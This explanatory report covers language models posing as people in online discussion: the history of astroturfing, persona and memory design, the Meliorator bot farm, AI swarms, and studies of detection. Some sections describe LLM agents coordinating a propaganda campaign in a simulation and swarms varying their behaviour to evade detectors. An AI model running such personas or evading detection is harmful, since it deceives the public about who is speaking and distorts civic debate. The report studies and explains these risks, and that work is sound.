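# Language models that simulate people in online discussion: how they work, how they are used for influence, and how they are detected

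## From paid commenters to language models

A language model is a computer program trained to predict the next piece of text, which also lets it write text. If a user tells it to write as a retired nurse in Ohio, it will produce posts and replies like those such a nurse might put on social media. The invented identity, with its history, opinions and style, is called a persona. A language model writing as a person in an online discussion is called a simulated participant. Researchers use simulated participants to study social media. Influence operators put them into real discussions, where other users mistake them for people.

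Governments and companies were paying people to pose as unconnected members of the public before language models could write coherent text, and most of the vocabulary for this deception dates from that time.

### What a language model is

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) describes how developers build a language model in two steps. They start with a neural network, a program whose output depends on many adjustable values called parameters, sometimes hundreds of billions of them. They then train it on web pages, scanned books, news articles and Wikipedia. The network repeatedly predicts the next word, and the training process adjusts the parameters so that later predictions come closer to what the human author wrote. The trained model generates new text in the same way: it picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

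This first step produces a base model, which only continues text. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of the input "What is 15 times 37?" A person wants the answer, 555, but a base model may just as plausibly continue with "What is 89 times 5?", as if the text were a school exam. An assistant model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and answer helpfully and politely, so it gives the number.

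The second step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. It costs far less than the first. Goldstein and colleagues estimated that training a leading model from scratch in 2022 cost tens of millions of dollars or more, while firms and wealthy individuals could afford to fine-tune an existing one. Fine-tuning can teach a model more than politeness. One researcher fine-tuned a freely available model on posts from the anonymous message board 4chan, then used it to put more than 30,000 posts on the board.

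That researcher could do so because the model was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters, run them and alter them. The developer cannot see what people do with such a model after they download it. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers. In September 2022 the largest model that anyone could download was two to three times smaller than the largest private ones. By November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

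A language model by itself only produces text, which someone has to post online. An agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so it can carry out a series of actions. It might read a thread, look up what its persona wrote last week, post a response and come back later to check for replies.

### Bots, sock puppets and false grassroots

A bot is an account run by software, whether or not it deceives anyone. Between 2014 and 2016, for example, political operatives used automated Twitter accounts to push chosen hashtags up the site's list of trending topics.

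A sock puppet is a false identity that a person operates by hand. In *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), a U.S. Department of Justice indictment of a Russian company and its staff, prosecutors allege that two employees each posted as several invented Americans. Language models blur the distinction between bots and sock puppets because software can now write the posts as well as publish them.

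Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means faking widespread grassroots support or opposition. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission sought public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and received more than 22 million. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the New York attorney general's office had found nearly 18 million of them to be fake, including millions from a campaign funded by the broadband industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reported that broadband firms had paid for 8.5 million.

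Those comments could deceive readers without containing a false statement. "I support the repeal" is an opinion, so a fact-checker has nothing to correct. The falsehood was the implied claim that a particular citizen had sent it. Accurate facts can be used in the same way. If one office posts a correct unemployment figure through a hundred accounts that pose as unconnected workers, it misleads readers about how many people are upset by the figure. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) includes this kind of deception in its definition of astroturfing. The accounts need not be automated or spread false news, but they always deceive the audience about who owns them and why they post.

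An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Goldstein and colleagues' definition applies whether or not the message is true and regardless of who sends it. The term is broader than astroturfing because an operation need not imitate a crowd. For example, Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, ran a website called the Inside Syria Media Center, which published articles under the names of journalists, some of them invented. Sympathetic publications reprinted the invented journalists' articles without knowing their origin. These articles relied on the authority of the press rather than on the appearance of widespread support that astroturfing creates.

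Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Under Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, the term applies only when false identities are central to the operation and the operators try to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. In 2020, Meta suspended a set of fake personas, linked to Brazilian politicians, that were posting polarising material about Brazilian politics.

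Coordination alone does not break Facebook's rule. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who observes that campaigns routinely enlist supporters for joint social media efforts, and Facebook looks for fake accounts before it applies the label. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), the company said that it acts on behaviour, regardless of who the operators are or what they say. This approach fits the nature of astroturfing, because a platform that removed only false statements would leave most of the deception in place.

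### Hired hands and scripted bots

The Internet Research Agency, the company in the 2018 indictment, worked from an office at 55 Savushkina Street in St Petersburg. Prosecutors say it had hundreds of employees and departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, computing and finance. In April 2014 it set up a unit to target the American public, known at times as the "translator project", which had more than eighty staff by July 2016. By September 2016 the parent programme, Project Lakhta, had a monthly budget of more than 73 million roubles (over $1.25 million), which also paid for work aimed at Russians and at other countries.

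Much of the work went into seeming American. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, staff called "specialists" worked day and night shifts matched to US time zones, and managers handed out lists of US holidays so that accounts could post appropriately on those days. Two employees toured nine states in June 2014 to gather intelligence. Reviewers checked that the specialists' posts looked authentic and sent back corrections. One reviewer told the person running "Secured Borders", a Facebook group about immigration, that it had too few posts criticising Hillary Clinton. A Twitter account posing as the Tennessee Republican Party gathered over 100,000 followers. The department's announcement, *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, stated that the indictment did not allege that any of this altered the 2016 election. Later research detected no effect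 of the agency's Twitter operation on opinions or turnout.

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) collects journalists' reports of pay and quotas at the agency and at an apparent offshoot, Cyber Front Z. Workers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and were expected to write from about five tweets to 25 comments an hour. Musser's average is 44 cents a post. Low wages made a large human operation affordable, but every additional post, reply or persona still took somebody's time. People who write in a foreign language also make mistakes, and investigators have often recognised such accounts by a misused idiom, or by a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe.

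Supervision was another expense. Schoch and colleagues explain that hired agents do not share the organiser's goals, and that the organiser can find out how little effort they put in only by watching them closely, which costs money. The agents therefore save effort, most easily by posting the same text from several accounts.

Scripted bots, which operatives were using in the same years, let one person cheaply make hundreds of accounts post at once. The bots could not compose new text, so whole networks posted identical lines, known as copypasta, which exposed them. Before language models, varied posts required human writers, which made them expensive. Twitter changed how it calculated trending topics to reduce the bots' effect. Goldstein and colleagues report that some well-funded state operators then moved back towards carefully developed personas run by people, while others kept their bots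 for likes and reposts, which require no writing.

### What Goldstein and colleagues expected

Their forecast grew out of an October 2021 workshop where OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together 30 specialists in disinformation and machine learning. It sorts the likely changes into three categories that disinformation researchers already used: actors, behaviour and content.

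They expected more actors to run influence campaigns. If text costs less, groups that could never have paid for an office of commenters can afford a campaign, and firms that sell propaganda gain an advantage by automating. There was already a hint of this in 2019, when a Harvard medical student, as an experiment, submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Volunteers who later read the comments could not tell them from comments written by people. The net neutrality campaign had needed industry money to do roughly what this student did.

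They foresaw old behaviour on a larger scale, such as testing messages on one platform before moving them to another. They also foresaw two new behaviours, rewriting articles for each kind of reader and using personas that converse with a target, composing each answer on the spot. They expected operators who knew little of the target's language or culture to produce fluent text. They also expected this content to be discovered less often, because a model that writes every post afresh leaves no copied text, or copypasta, to find.

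They described much of this as a possibility rather than a prediction. Models in 2022 became incoherent over long passages and made up facts. They also had no information about events after their training, which seriously limited their use for commenting on the news. It was also unclear whether propagandists would invest in using them.

Musser put numbers on the cost of writing. At 2023 prices a machine-written post cost between $0.0006 and $0.024, against the 44 cents for a human one. Few operators would let a model post unchecked, so the more realistic comparison is with a team in which the model drafts and a person approves. Let *α* be how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, and *p* the share of drafts good enough to use. Since running the model costs so little, the team is cheaper whenever, approximately,

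*α* > 1/*p*

If a person can review a model's drafts four times as fast as they can write their own, the model saves money when just over one draft in four is usable. Musser similarly estimated that a model's output had to be usable only about 25% of the time to save money, and that a highly reliable model could cut the cost of producing content by up to 70%.

Musser's result is strong but covers only the cost of producing text. It leaves out the cost of maintaining accounts and getting posts in front of readers, which may be higher for some operations. An operator who spends mostly on maintaining accounts would save little even if text were free.

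### The bot farm of 2024

A Russian project that began in 2022 aimed to reduce those other costs. In July 2024 American authorities seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, and X suspended those it had not already removed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* recounts the project's history from court affidavits. A deputy editor-in-chief at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, led the development of software for running a bot farm, a network of false accounts, because RT's leadership wanted ways of reaching people beyond television. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, created a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members included RT employees, and they had access to the bot farm.

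The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with Canadian and Dutch agencies, describes a control panel with one tab for "souls", the false identities, and another for "thoughts", the actions they would carry out. An operator chose a type of persona, and the program filled in the rest, including location, political views and biography, then registered the account. Some personas had full profiles with AI-generated photographs and did most of the posting. Others had nearly blank profiles and were used to like existing posts. An operator could now fill in a form to do work that had occupied rooms of specialists in St Petersburg, who invented American personas and kept track of them.

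American officials called the bot farm "AI-enhanced", but the public evidence does not show that a language model wrote the posts. According to the advisory, the software chose the topic and framing of messages to suit each persona. The advisory links AI specifically to the profile photographs and does not name a language model as the author of the posts. In several of the examples that the U.S. Department of Justice published, an invented American simply shares a video of Vladimir Putin. The case is good evidence that creating and maintaining identities had become easy, but weak evidence for the forecast about content.

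The specialists of 2016 could argue with other users, but Meliorator's operators preferred to avoid conversation. Although the software could receive and answer direct messages, it generally avoided doing so to limit the need to respond in real time, according to the FBI advisory.

Agents would make replying cheap because operators would not have to pay commenters to do it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) use the term AI swarm for a set of coordinated agents that keep lasting identities and memories, adapt to the responses they get, and need little human direction. They write that older networks relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. A swarm could vary its wording from one account to the next and answer each person who replied. They say that much of the harm they describe depends on how platforms and governments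 respond.

How much this matters depends on three questions. How well can a model simulate a person, both in a single post and over months of conversation? Who can obtain a model that will do this, and can anyone take that access away? How can platforms and researchers find the accounts once they no longer repeat one another?

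## How a model plays one person, and how many are run together

The software behind a simulated participant produces each reply by assembling a document, called a prompt, and giving it to a language model to continue. The prompt contains the thread so far and a description of the persona. It may also contain samples of the persona's writing, and facts or memories that the software has looked up for that reply.

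### One reply

Call the thread *T*, the description of the persona *D*, the examples of style *E* and the retrieved facts *R*. For a reply *y* consisting of the words *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ, the probability that the model writes exactly that reply is

*P*(*y* | *T, D, E, R*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *T, D, E, R*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *T, D, E, R*) × … × *P*(*y*ₙ | *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁, *T, D, E, R*)

The upright bar means "given". At each step the model assigns a probability to every word it could write next, given the prompt and the words it has already written, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model's parameters are the same for every persona, so a simulated retired nurse in Ohio and a simulated student in Leeds differ only in the text to the right of the bar.

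Suppose a local forum is discussing whether the county should close its clinic on Sundays, and a model has begun a reply with "I worked there as a". From the thread alone, it might give "nurse" a probability of 0.2. If the prompt includes the retired nurse's biography, that might rise to 0.9. Choosing "nurse" then makes a later remark about night shifts more likely and one about invoices less likely. Samples of her earlier posts, all short and in lower case, make a reply in the same form more likely. If the prompt also includes a retrieved post from last month, in which she wrote that her husband had waited four hours in an emergency room, the model can mention the wait and is less likely to contradict it.

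Even a one-line description of a person can greatly change the output. In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to fill imaginary forums with invented members. A persona described as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer" produced a post about a match Federer had lost the night before. Another, "a struggling musician and a troll", produced one suggesting the Grammy awards were rigged. The forum's rules also go into the prompt. In one illustration, a designer adds a rule asking members to be encouraging, and the model writes far fewer trolling replies.

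Giving a model examples of a person's writing can do less than expected to make it match their style. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) showed a small model posts from X with a real user's replies, then had it answer a new post as that user. Its English replies were about a third longer than the real ones and scored only 0.019 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences and gives 1 for a perfect match. Fine-tuning the model on users' replies raised the score to 0.239. BLEU is a harsh test here, because the same person might have used quite different words on another day. The extra length is stronger evidence that the model didn't follow the examples well, because the prompt included short replies and it still wrote long ones. A larger model might have followed them better.

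Because the model draws each word at random, the same prompt can yield many different replies. *Social Simulacra* gives the example of a doctoral student who posts that she is stuck on a paper. In one version a troll tells her to try another field, in another a fellow student sympathises, and in a third somebody tries to sell her coaching. The paper's tool shows designers several such outcomes so that they do not mistake one for a forecast. The randomness also means that a hundred machine-run accounts need not post the same copied text.

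### Giving a persona a memory

A persona that posts for months accumulates more history than fits in the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once. Irrelevant history can also make the model's replies worse well before the window is full, so the software has to choose a few memories to include in the prompt for each reply.

The best-known method comes from Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who built a small simulated town called Smallville and populated it with 25 agents running on a version of ChatGPT. Each agent has a memory stream, a list of everything it has observed or done, written in ordinary sentences. Each entry carries the time the software created it and the time the software last retrieved it. When the agent has to act, the software gives every memory a score:

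score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour in the simulated world since the software last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six days. Importance is a whole number from 1 (brushing one's teeth) to 10 (a break-up) that the language model assigns when the memory is created. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is near 1 when the texts are about the same thing.

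These three quantities have different ranges, so the software rescales each one linearly, with the lowest value among the stored memories becoming 0 and the highest becoming 1. The general formula allows a different weight for each term, but Park and colleagues set all the weights to 1. The top-scoring memories that fit in the context window go into the prompt as the *R* of the earlier formula.

Suppose the retired nurse has three memories, which the software last retrieved 1, 20 and 100 hours ago. Someone in the thread asks about waiting times at the clinic. The table gives each raw value, followed by its rescaled value.

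| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate toast for breakfast (1 hour) | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.10 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Quarrelled with a neighbour over parking (20 hours) | 0.905 → 0.77 | 5 → 0.57 | 0.31 → 0.30 | 1.64 |
| Husband waited four hours in the emergency room (100 hours) | 0.606 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.00 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, the emergency-room memory goes in. If the thread then turns to parking, the raw relevance figures become 0.10, 0.90 and 0.18. The quarrel's score rises to 2.34 and the emergency-room memory's score drops to 1.10. The emergency-room memory had kept 60% of its recency, but rescaling reduced that to zero because the other two memories were fresher. Recency is counted from the last time a memory was retrieved, so a story that the persona has just told is more likely to come up again.

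Retrieval alone produces shallow answers. When Park and colleagues asked the agent playing Klaus, a student, which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, it picked the neighbour he passed most often, with whom he had never had a real conversation. To address this, they added a step called reflection. Once the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a simulated day, the software gives the model the latest 100 memories. The model generates questions about them and then general conclusions, such as that Klaus is devoted to his research. The software stores these conclusions in the memory stream and can retrieve them like any other memory. With reflection, the agent chose Maria, who shared Klaus's interest in research. The agents also write plans for the day and store them in the stream.

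To measure how much each part contributed, Park and colleagues removed them in turn and interviewed the agents. One hundred people, who could watch a replay of an agent's life and read its memories, ranked the answers by believability. On a rating scale like the one used for chess players, the full design scored 29.9. It scored 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 with no access to the memory stream. Paid workers who wrote answers in character scored 23.0, but they were not skilled impersonators, so their score is a modest standard. Memory accounted for just over half of the gain, at least over two simulated days.

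Later systems keep the basic idea. *GATSim* (2025), a simulator of how people travel around a city, adds up recency, importance and a matching score, which can be based on keywords, meaning, or place and time. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) still has the language model rate each memory's importance, and it retrieves memories by a weighted score.

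### From one writer to a whole platform

The simplest way to simulate a crowd is to have one model write everyone's posts. SimReddit, the tool in *Social Simulacra*, takes as input a short statement of a forum's purpose, the forum's rules, and about ten sample personas. The model expands these personas into a thousand, then writes posts and replies in their names. The personas have no memories, so nothing carries over from one thread to the next.

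SimReddit is meant for people who are planning a forum. They can test the forum with a few friends, but friends seldom troll one another, and the worst problems appear only when a forum is full. Park and colleagues gave SimReddit to 16 designers, who said they usually waited for trouble before writing rules against it. One, who was planning a forum for events around Pittsburgh, found simulated members looking for friends to go sightseeing with, a use the designer had not thought of. Another found simulated Russian trolls changing the tone of a forum on international affairs. Designers can also insert a moderator's comment to see how a thread might continue. SimReddit does not predict what will happen in a real forum, and its makers do not claim that it does.

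In Smallville, each agent instead has its own memory and acts on what it has seen. Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and told no other agent about it. Over two simulated days, 12 others heard about the party through conversation, and five of them came. When interviewed, three of the seven who stayed away cited conflicting plans. The other four had expressed interest but never planned to go. Simulating the two days with 25 agents took several real days and cost thousands of dollars.

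A simulated social network has a feed where Smallville has streets. Münker and colleagues describe such a network with three functions, which run in a loop for each user *i*:

1. The platform function *r* takes all the messages sent to the user and returns the ones the user will see. It can rank or filter them, add advertisements, or attach warnings.
2. The update function *u* combines those messages with the user's current state, which is the history of every discussion the user has taken part in, to give a new state.
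3. The behaviour function *b* turns the new state into the user's next messages, which go to the platform and start the loop again.

In a simulation with language models, *b* is the model writing a reply and *u* is the memory system. Separating them from *r* lets a researcher change the platform while keeping the same users. For example, a researcher could run the same thousand agents with a chronological feed and then with one that favours popular posts, and measure the hate speech in each run. On a real network, only the company that owns it can make this comparison, and it would be experimenting on its users, often without their knowledge. The results also have a legal use. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose to civic discourse, and Münker and colleagues argue that simulation is the best way to find out whether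 a different ranking would have done less harm.

The comparison is only as accurate as the simulated users. If they respond to an angry post more mildly than people would, the popular feed will look safer than it is. Münker and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how far *b* and *r* differ from observed behaviour and publish that error with every finding. Their own experiments tested only *b*. In *Generative Agents*, Park and colleagues recommend using simulated people to explore early ideas, or for studies too risky to run on volunteers, but never as a replacement for human participants.

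### What makes a set of agents a swarm

An influence operator could run the same kind of agents on a real platform. In their January 2026 *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues list five properties of a malicious AI swarm: lasting identities and memories, coordination, adaptation, little human direction, and the ability to work across several platforms. The agents pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and they adapt in real time to replies, engagement and platform signals.

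Schroeder and colleagues also list five capabilities that matter for influence operations. One person could direct thousands of personas, with each agent adjusting to its surroundings and periodically checking in with a central program. Agents could map who follows whom, find receptive communities and adopt their concerns. They could vary their slang, photographs and posting times to evade detectors that look for accounts behaving alike. They could test many versions of a message, keep the ones that attract the most engagement and repeat the process faster than any human team. Because they don't need sleep or wages, they could also stay in a community for years.

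Most of this is a projection from what the components can do, and the article presents it as one. Schroeder and colleagues write that swarms may run millions of small experiments to test messages if they have "sufficient signals", meaning enough reactions to tell one version from another. A network that few people read would get hardly any reactions, however fast its software ran.

The word "swarm" is also easy to apply too widely. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks for African countries, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) point out that neither a large volume of machine-written political posts nor a set of fake accounts reposting central messages on a schedule is a swarm. They rank the possibilities in levels.

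| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content production | Writes, translates, summarises or varies messages | Run the operation |
| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Maintains accounts with different identities and a common message | Direct most of what the accounts do |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaigning | Changes messages or targets in response to engagement, and coordinates the accounts | Supervise less |
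| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Also changes intermediate objectives and reallocates tasks | Set the campaign going |

The Russian bot farm of 2024 fits best on the second level, since its software maintained the identities but operators ran the accounts. The fourth level is speculative. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues treat persistence, coordination and adaptation as matters of degree, so an operation can move up the levels gradually. The definition in *Science* requires a swarm to work across platforms, while theirs requires what they call collective agency, the system's capacity to share out work and revise tactics among its agents. An investigator would find collective agency hard to establish from outside, because accounts that change tactics together may be following one person's order.

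As of October 2026 they found no clear evidence that anyone was running fully autonomous swarms at scale.

### Ten operators in a simulated feed

Researchers at the University of Southern California, the University of Naples Federico II and Northwestern University tested coordination, the property that most clearly separates a swarm from a collection of bots (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*). They built a simulated platform resembling X and put 50 large language model (LLM) agents on it. Ten ran an influence campaign, with instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they had at first. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 leaned towards the campaign's politics and half leaned against.

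All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. In each round an agent received up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half picked at random from the rest. It could post, reply, share, follow or stay silent. A run lasted 50 rounds, and the team repeated each condition ten times.

The three conditions differed in how the operators worked together. In the first, they shared only a goal and did not know who the other operators were. In the second, they also received a list of their teammates. In the third, they also held a private discussion every five rounds. Each operator read figures on how the campaign was going and made three recommendations. A separate agent then ranked the most popular ones and sent the top five to all the operators as the plan.

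| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that went to other operators | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Density of links among operators (1 = every possible link) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what pairs of operators reposted | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Reposts by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
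| Replies by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Knowing who their teammates were tightened the operators' network about as much as joint planning did, but planning had more effect on what they wrote and reposted. As coordination increased, ordinary agents shared the campaign's posts more often, but they did not reply more, and the audience did not become more varied. A larger run, with 100 operators among 500 agents over 300 rounds, showed the same general pattern. In their logs, the operators gave reasons that a human campaigner would recognise, such as reposting a message because several teammates' reposts had already given it momentum.

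The experiment does not quite show that simply telling the agents who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as strategy meetings, which *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the university's own account, presents as the most striking result. The paper's appendix shows that operators in the second condition were given their teammates' names and also told that they had to coordinate with them. The jump from 0.83 to 0.96 may therefore come from the names, the order, or both. Running a version with the names but no order would settle the matter.

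The first condition is better evidence that coordination can arise without instructions. Its operators did not know one another, yet 83% of their reposts were of other operators' posts. Other operators made up only 9 of the 49 accounts each could repost. This need not involve much strategy, however. Every operator's goal was to spread a hashtag that at first only operators had, so an agent that reposted anything with the hashtag would mostly repost its teammates.

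Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that automated coordination is "not a future threat" because it is already technically possible. That is a fair reading for the coordination itself, since the agents divided their attention, supported one another and revised their plans for 50 rounds with no person involved. Doing this on a real platform would put them on the third level of the ladder. The result depends on using a capable model, because smaller models often failed to write campaign posts that suited the context.

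The figures for reposts by ordinary users are much weaker evidence about the public. Those users were also language models, and the platform had no moderators and suspended nobody. One account in five belonged to the campaign, a far higher share than in real operations. Orlando and colleagues ask readers to treat the repost figures as comparisons between the three conditions, not as estimates of real influence.

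### Where the simulations break

Personas drift as they interact with other agents. In Smallville, other agents kept offering Isabella ideas for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These had little to do with her character, but she rarely refused. When Park and colleagues later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. The memory system that keeps a character consistent from day to day also helps to explain this drift. A persona begins as a paragraph of description, and every conversation adds to the record from which the software retrieves memories. After enough conversations, other characters' interests can outnumber the persona's own in the prompt.

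Isabella's readiness to agree has another cause. Park and colleagues attribute it to the training that makes a model follow instructions, which also seems to make it polite and cooperative. For example, the agent playing Mei would greet her husband formally, ask about his day and end by saying it had been good talking to him. Researchers who simulate a forum with agents like this will underestimate how badly an argument can go. A propagandist also has little use for a fake account that gives way to everyone who disagrees with it.

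Memory fails in smaller ways too. The agent playing Tom, a shopkeeper, remembered that he meant to discuss the mayoral election at Isabella's party but was not sure there was a party, because the software had retrieved one memory and missed the other. Isabella correctly recalled that a neighbour was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Another agent credited a neighbour named Adam Smith with writing *The Wealth of Nations*. Park and colleagues also warn that a carefully worded conversation might convince an agent of an event that never happened. Any user on a real platform could try this, and a persona that accepts a false account of its past may reveal that it is simulated.

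Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report that models perform considerably worse in many African languages than in English, and that a grammatical sentence can still be wrong for its political and cultural setting. Such mistakes make a persona easier to recognise as fake. But the shortage of training data in those languages also weakens the tools that platforms use to find fake accounts, so it does not clearly favour either the platforms or the people running the personas.

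Some of the hardest things for an influence campaign to get, working accounts and an audience, don't come from the model. In the University of Southern California simulation, the ten operators started with working accounts, and the platform showed every user posts from strangers, so the campaign had an audience from the first round. A real operator has to build up the accounts and the audience, and Musser's estimates left out the cost of doing so. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note the same gap in newer experiments that used small models on ordinary computers to produce political messages.

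For this reason, they expect operations that combine people and models to come before autonomous ones. In what they call "cyborg" propaganda, models draft and translate the messages and maintain the personas' histories, while people supply the strategy, local knowledge and accounts. Those people may be influencers, activists or ordinary citizens who already have followers, and they choose which drafts to edit and post under their own names.

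## How well people can tell the difference

An operator has less need for people to edit a model's drafts if readers already mistake those drafts for human writing. Researchers have tested whether people can tell machine-written text from human text. In tests that set a language model against a person, judges correctly identified the person between 27% and 79% of the time, though both the models and the tests differed.

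### What a score depends on

More text makes the difference easier to spot. If the retired nurse from Ohio posts only "Sundays were always the worst," a judge has almost no evidence, because thousands of people could have written that. In a whole thread, a judge might notice that six supposed strangers all write in the same tidy paragraphs.

Whether judges see the machine alone or next to a person also matters. In Human or Not?, a 2023 online game with more than 1.5 million players, each player chatted with one stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a bot. According to Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, players were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. They leaned towards answering "human", which makes any machine seem more convincing. Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish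 GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used the same one-partner format. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, gave reasons to expect better judgements when a person and a machine appear side by side. The judge can compare the machine with a real person instead of an imagined one, and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

A judge who takes part in the conversation can ask questions and follow up on suspicious answers, while a reader has only the text. A judge's score also depends on the human text used for comparison. People who post for their own reasons write differently from people paid to fill a thread, and stilted human text makes a model's text harder to pick out.

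The participants in all these tests knew that some of the writers were machines. Ordinary forum users get no such warning, so they are probably less suspicious.

### The Collective Turing Test

The most careful test of whole threads is *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected real Reddit discussions from December 2023, on subjects such as food, health and sport, and had either GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B write a parallel version of each. The model wrote one comment at a time, given the post and the comments generated so far. The researchers kept the structure of the original thread, including who replied to whom and roughly how long each comment was, and gave both versions the same invented usernames and profile pictures, so that only the words differed.

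In May 2025, researchers recruited 251 English speakers online. Each person saw six pairs of threads, side by side, and chose the human thread in each pair. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, 203 participants and 1,205 judgements remained. Participants identified the human thread 61% of the time overall, 66% when the other thread came from GPT-4o and 56% when it came from Llama 3.

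Since guessing alone gives 50%, these figures overstate how much people could see. Suppose a judge really can tell the difference in a fraction *k* of pairs and guesses in the rest. Then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2 × accuracy − 1

On a simple model in which participants either could tell the difference or guessed, an accuracy of 61% means that they could tell in 22% of pairs (*k*) and guessed in the other 78%. The value of *k* is 32% for GPT-4o and only 12% for Llama 3. This calculation ignores the possibility that some threads actively mislead people.

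Bouleimen and colleagues expected longer threads to be easier to judge, because they give a model more chances to make mistakes. They showed participants between one and 16 comments and found no steady effect of length. When they analysed each length separately, only the eight-comment threads were clearly easier than single comments. Their estimates imply that accuracy against Llama 3 rose from 49% with one comment to 66% with eight, then fell to 55% with 16. Participants may have lost concentration in the longest threads, but the fall could also be chance, because each length had only about 200 judgements.

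The researchers then looked at how the 58 participants who got at least 80% of their answers right said they had recognised the machine. Just under half mentioned formal, over-polished language, and about a fifth mentioned a lack of typos and slang. (The paper's table lists the first figure under formality, but its text attributes it to tone.) Another fifth noticed that commenters lacked personality or agreed with one another too much, although the researchers had told the models not to express agreement explicitly. Some complained that the machine's comments were too long, although they were about as long as the human ones. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that the models conveyed less information in the same number of words.

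These cues are plausible, but the people who named them may not have been especially good judges. Each participant judged six pairs, so a score of 80% meant getting at least five right. If every participant had a 61% chance of judging each pair correctly, about 50 of the 203 would have reached that score by luck, compared with the 58 who did.

In 2022, Park and colleagues ran a similar test on conversations written by GPT-3, and participants recognised the machine-written ones 59% of the time. Comparing this figure with 61% does not show whether models improved over the following three years, because the human conversations in the 2022 test came, according to Bouleimen and colleagues, from crowdworkers recruited to write comments following on from real Reddit ones. People paid to invent replies have no stake in the argument and may write as blandly as a model does, so GPT-3 might have been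 much easier to spot beside real Reddit users.

### Turing's 30%

Bouleimen and colleagues write that their 39% error rate exceeds the 30% "traditionally associated with passing the Turing Test". The 30% figure comes from Alan Turing's 1950 article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He did not offer this forecast as a definition of success.

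An error rate of 30% would also be too low a threshold for calling a machine indistinguishable from a person. In a choice between two threads, a person who guesses is wrong half the time, so even an error rate of 39% means that people can still see some difference. Jones and Bergen instead set the threshold at 50%. In their own study, ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules, came close to 30%, fooling online participants 27% of the time.

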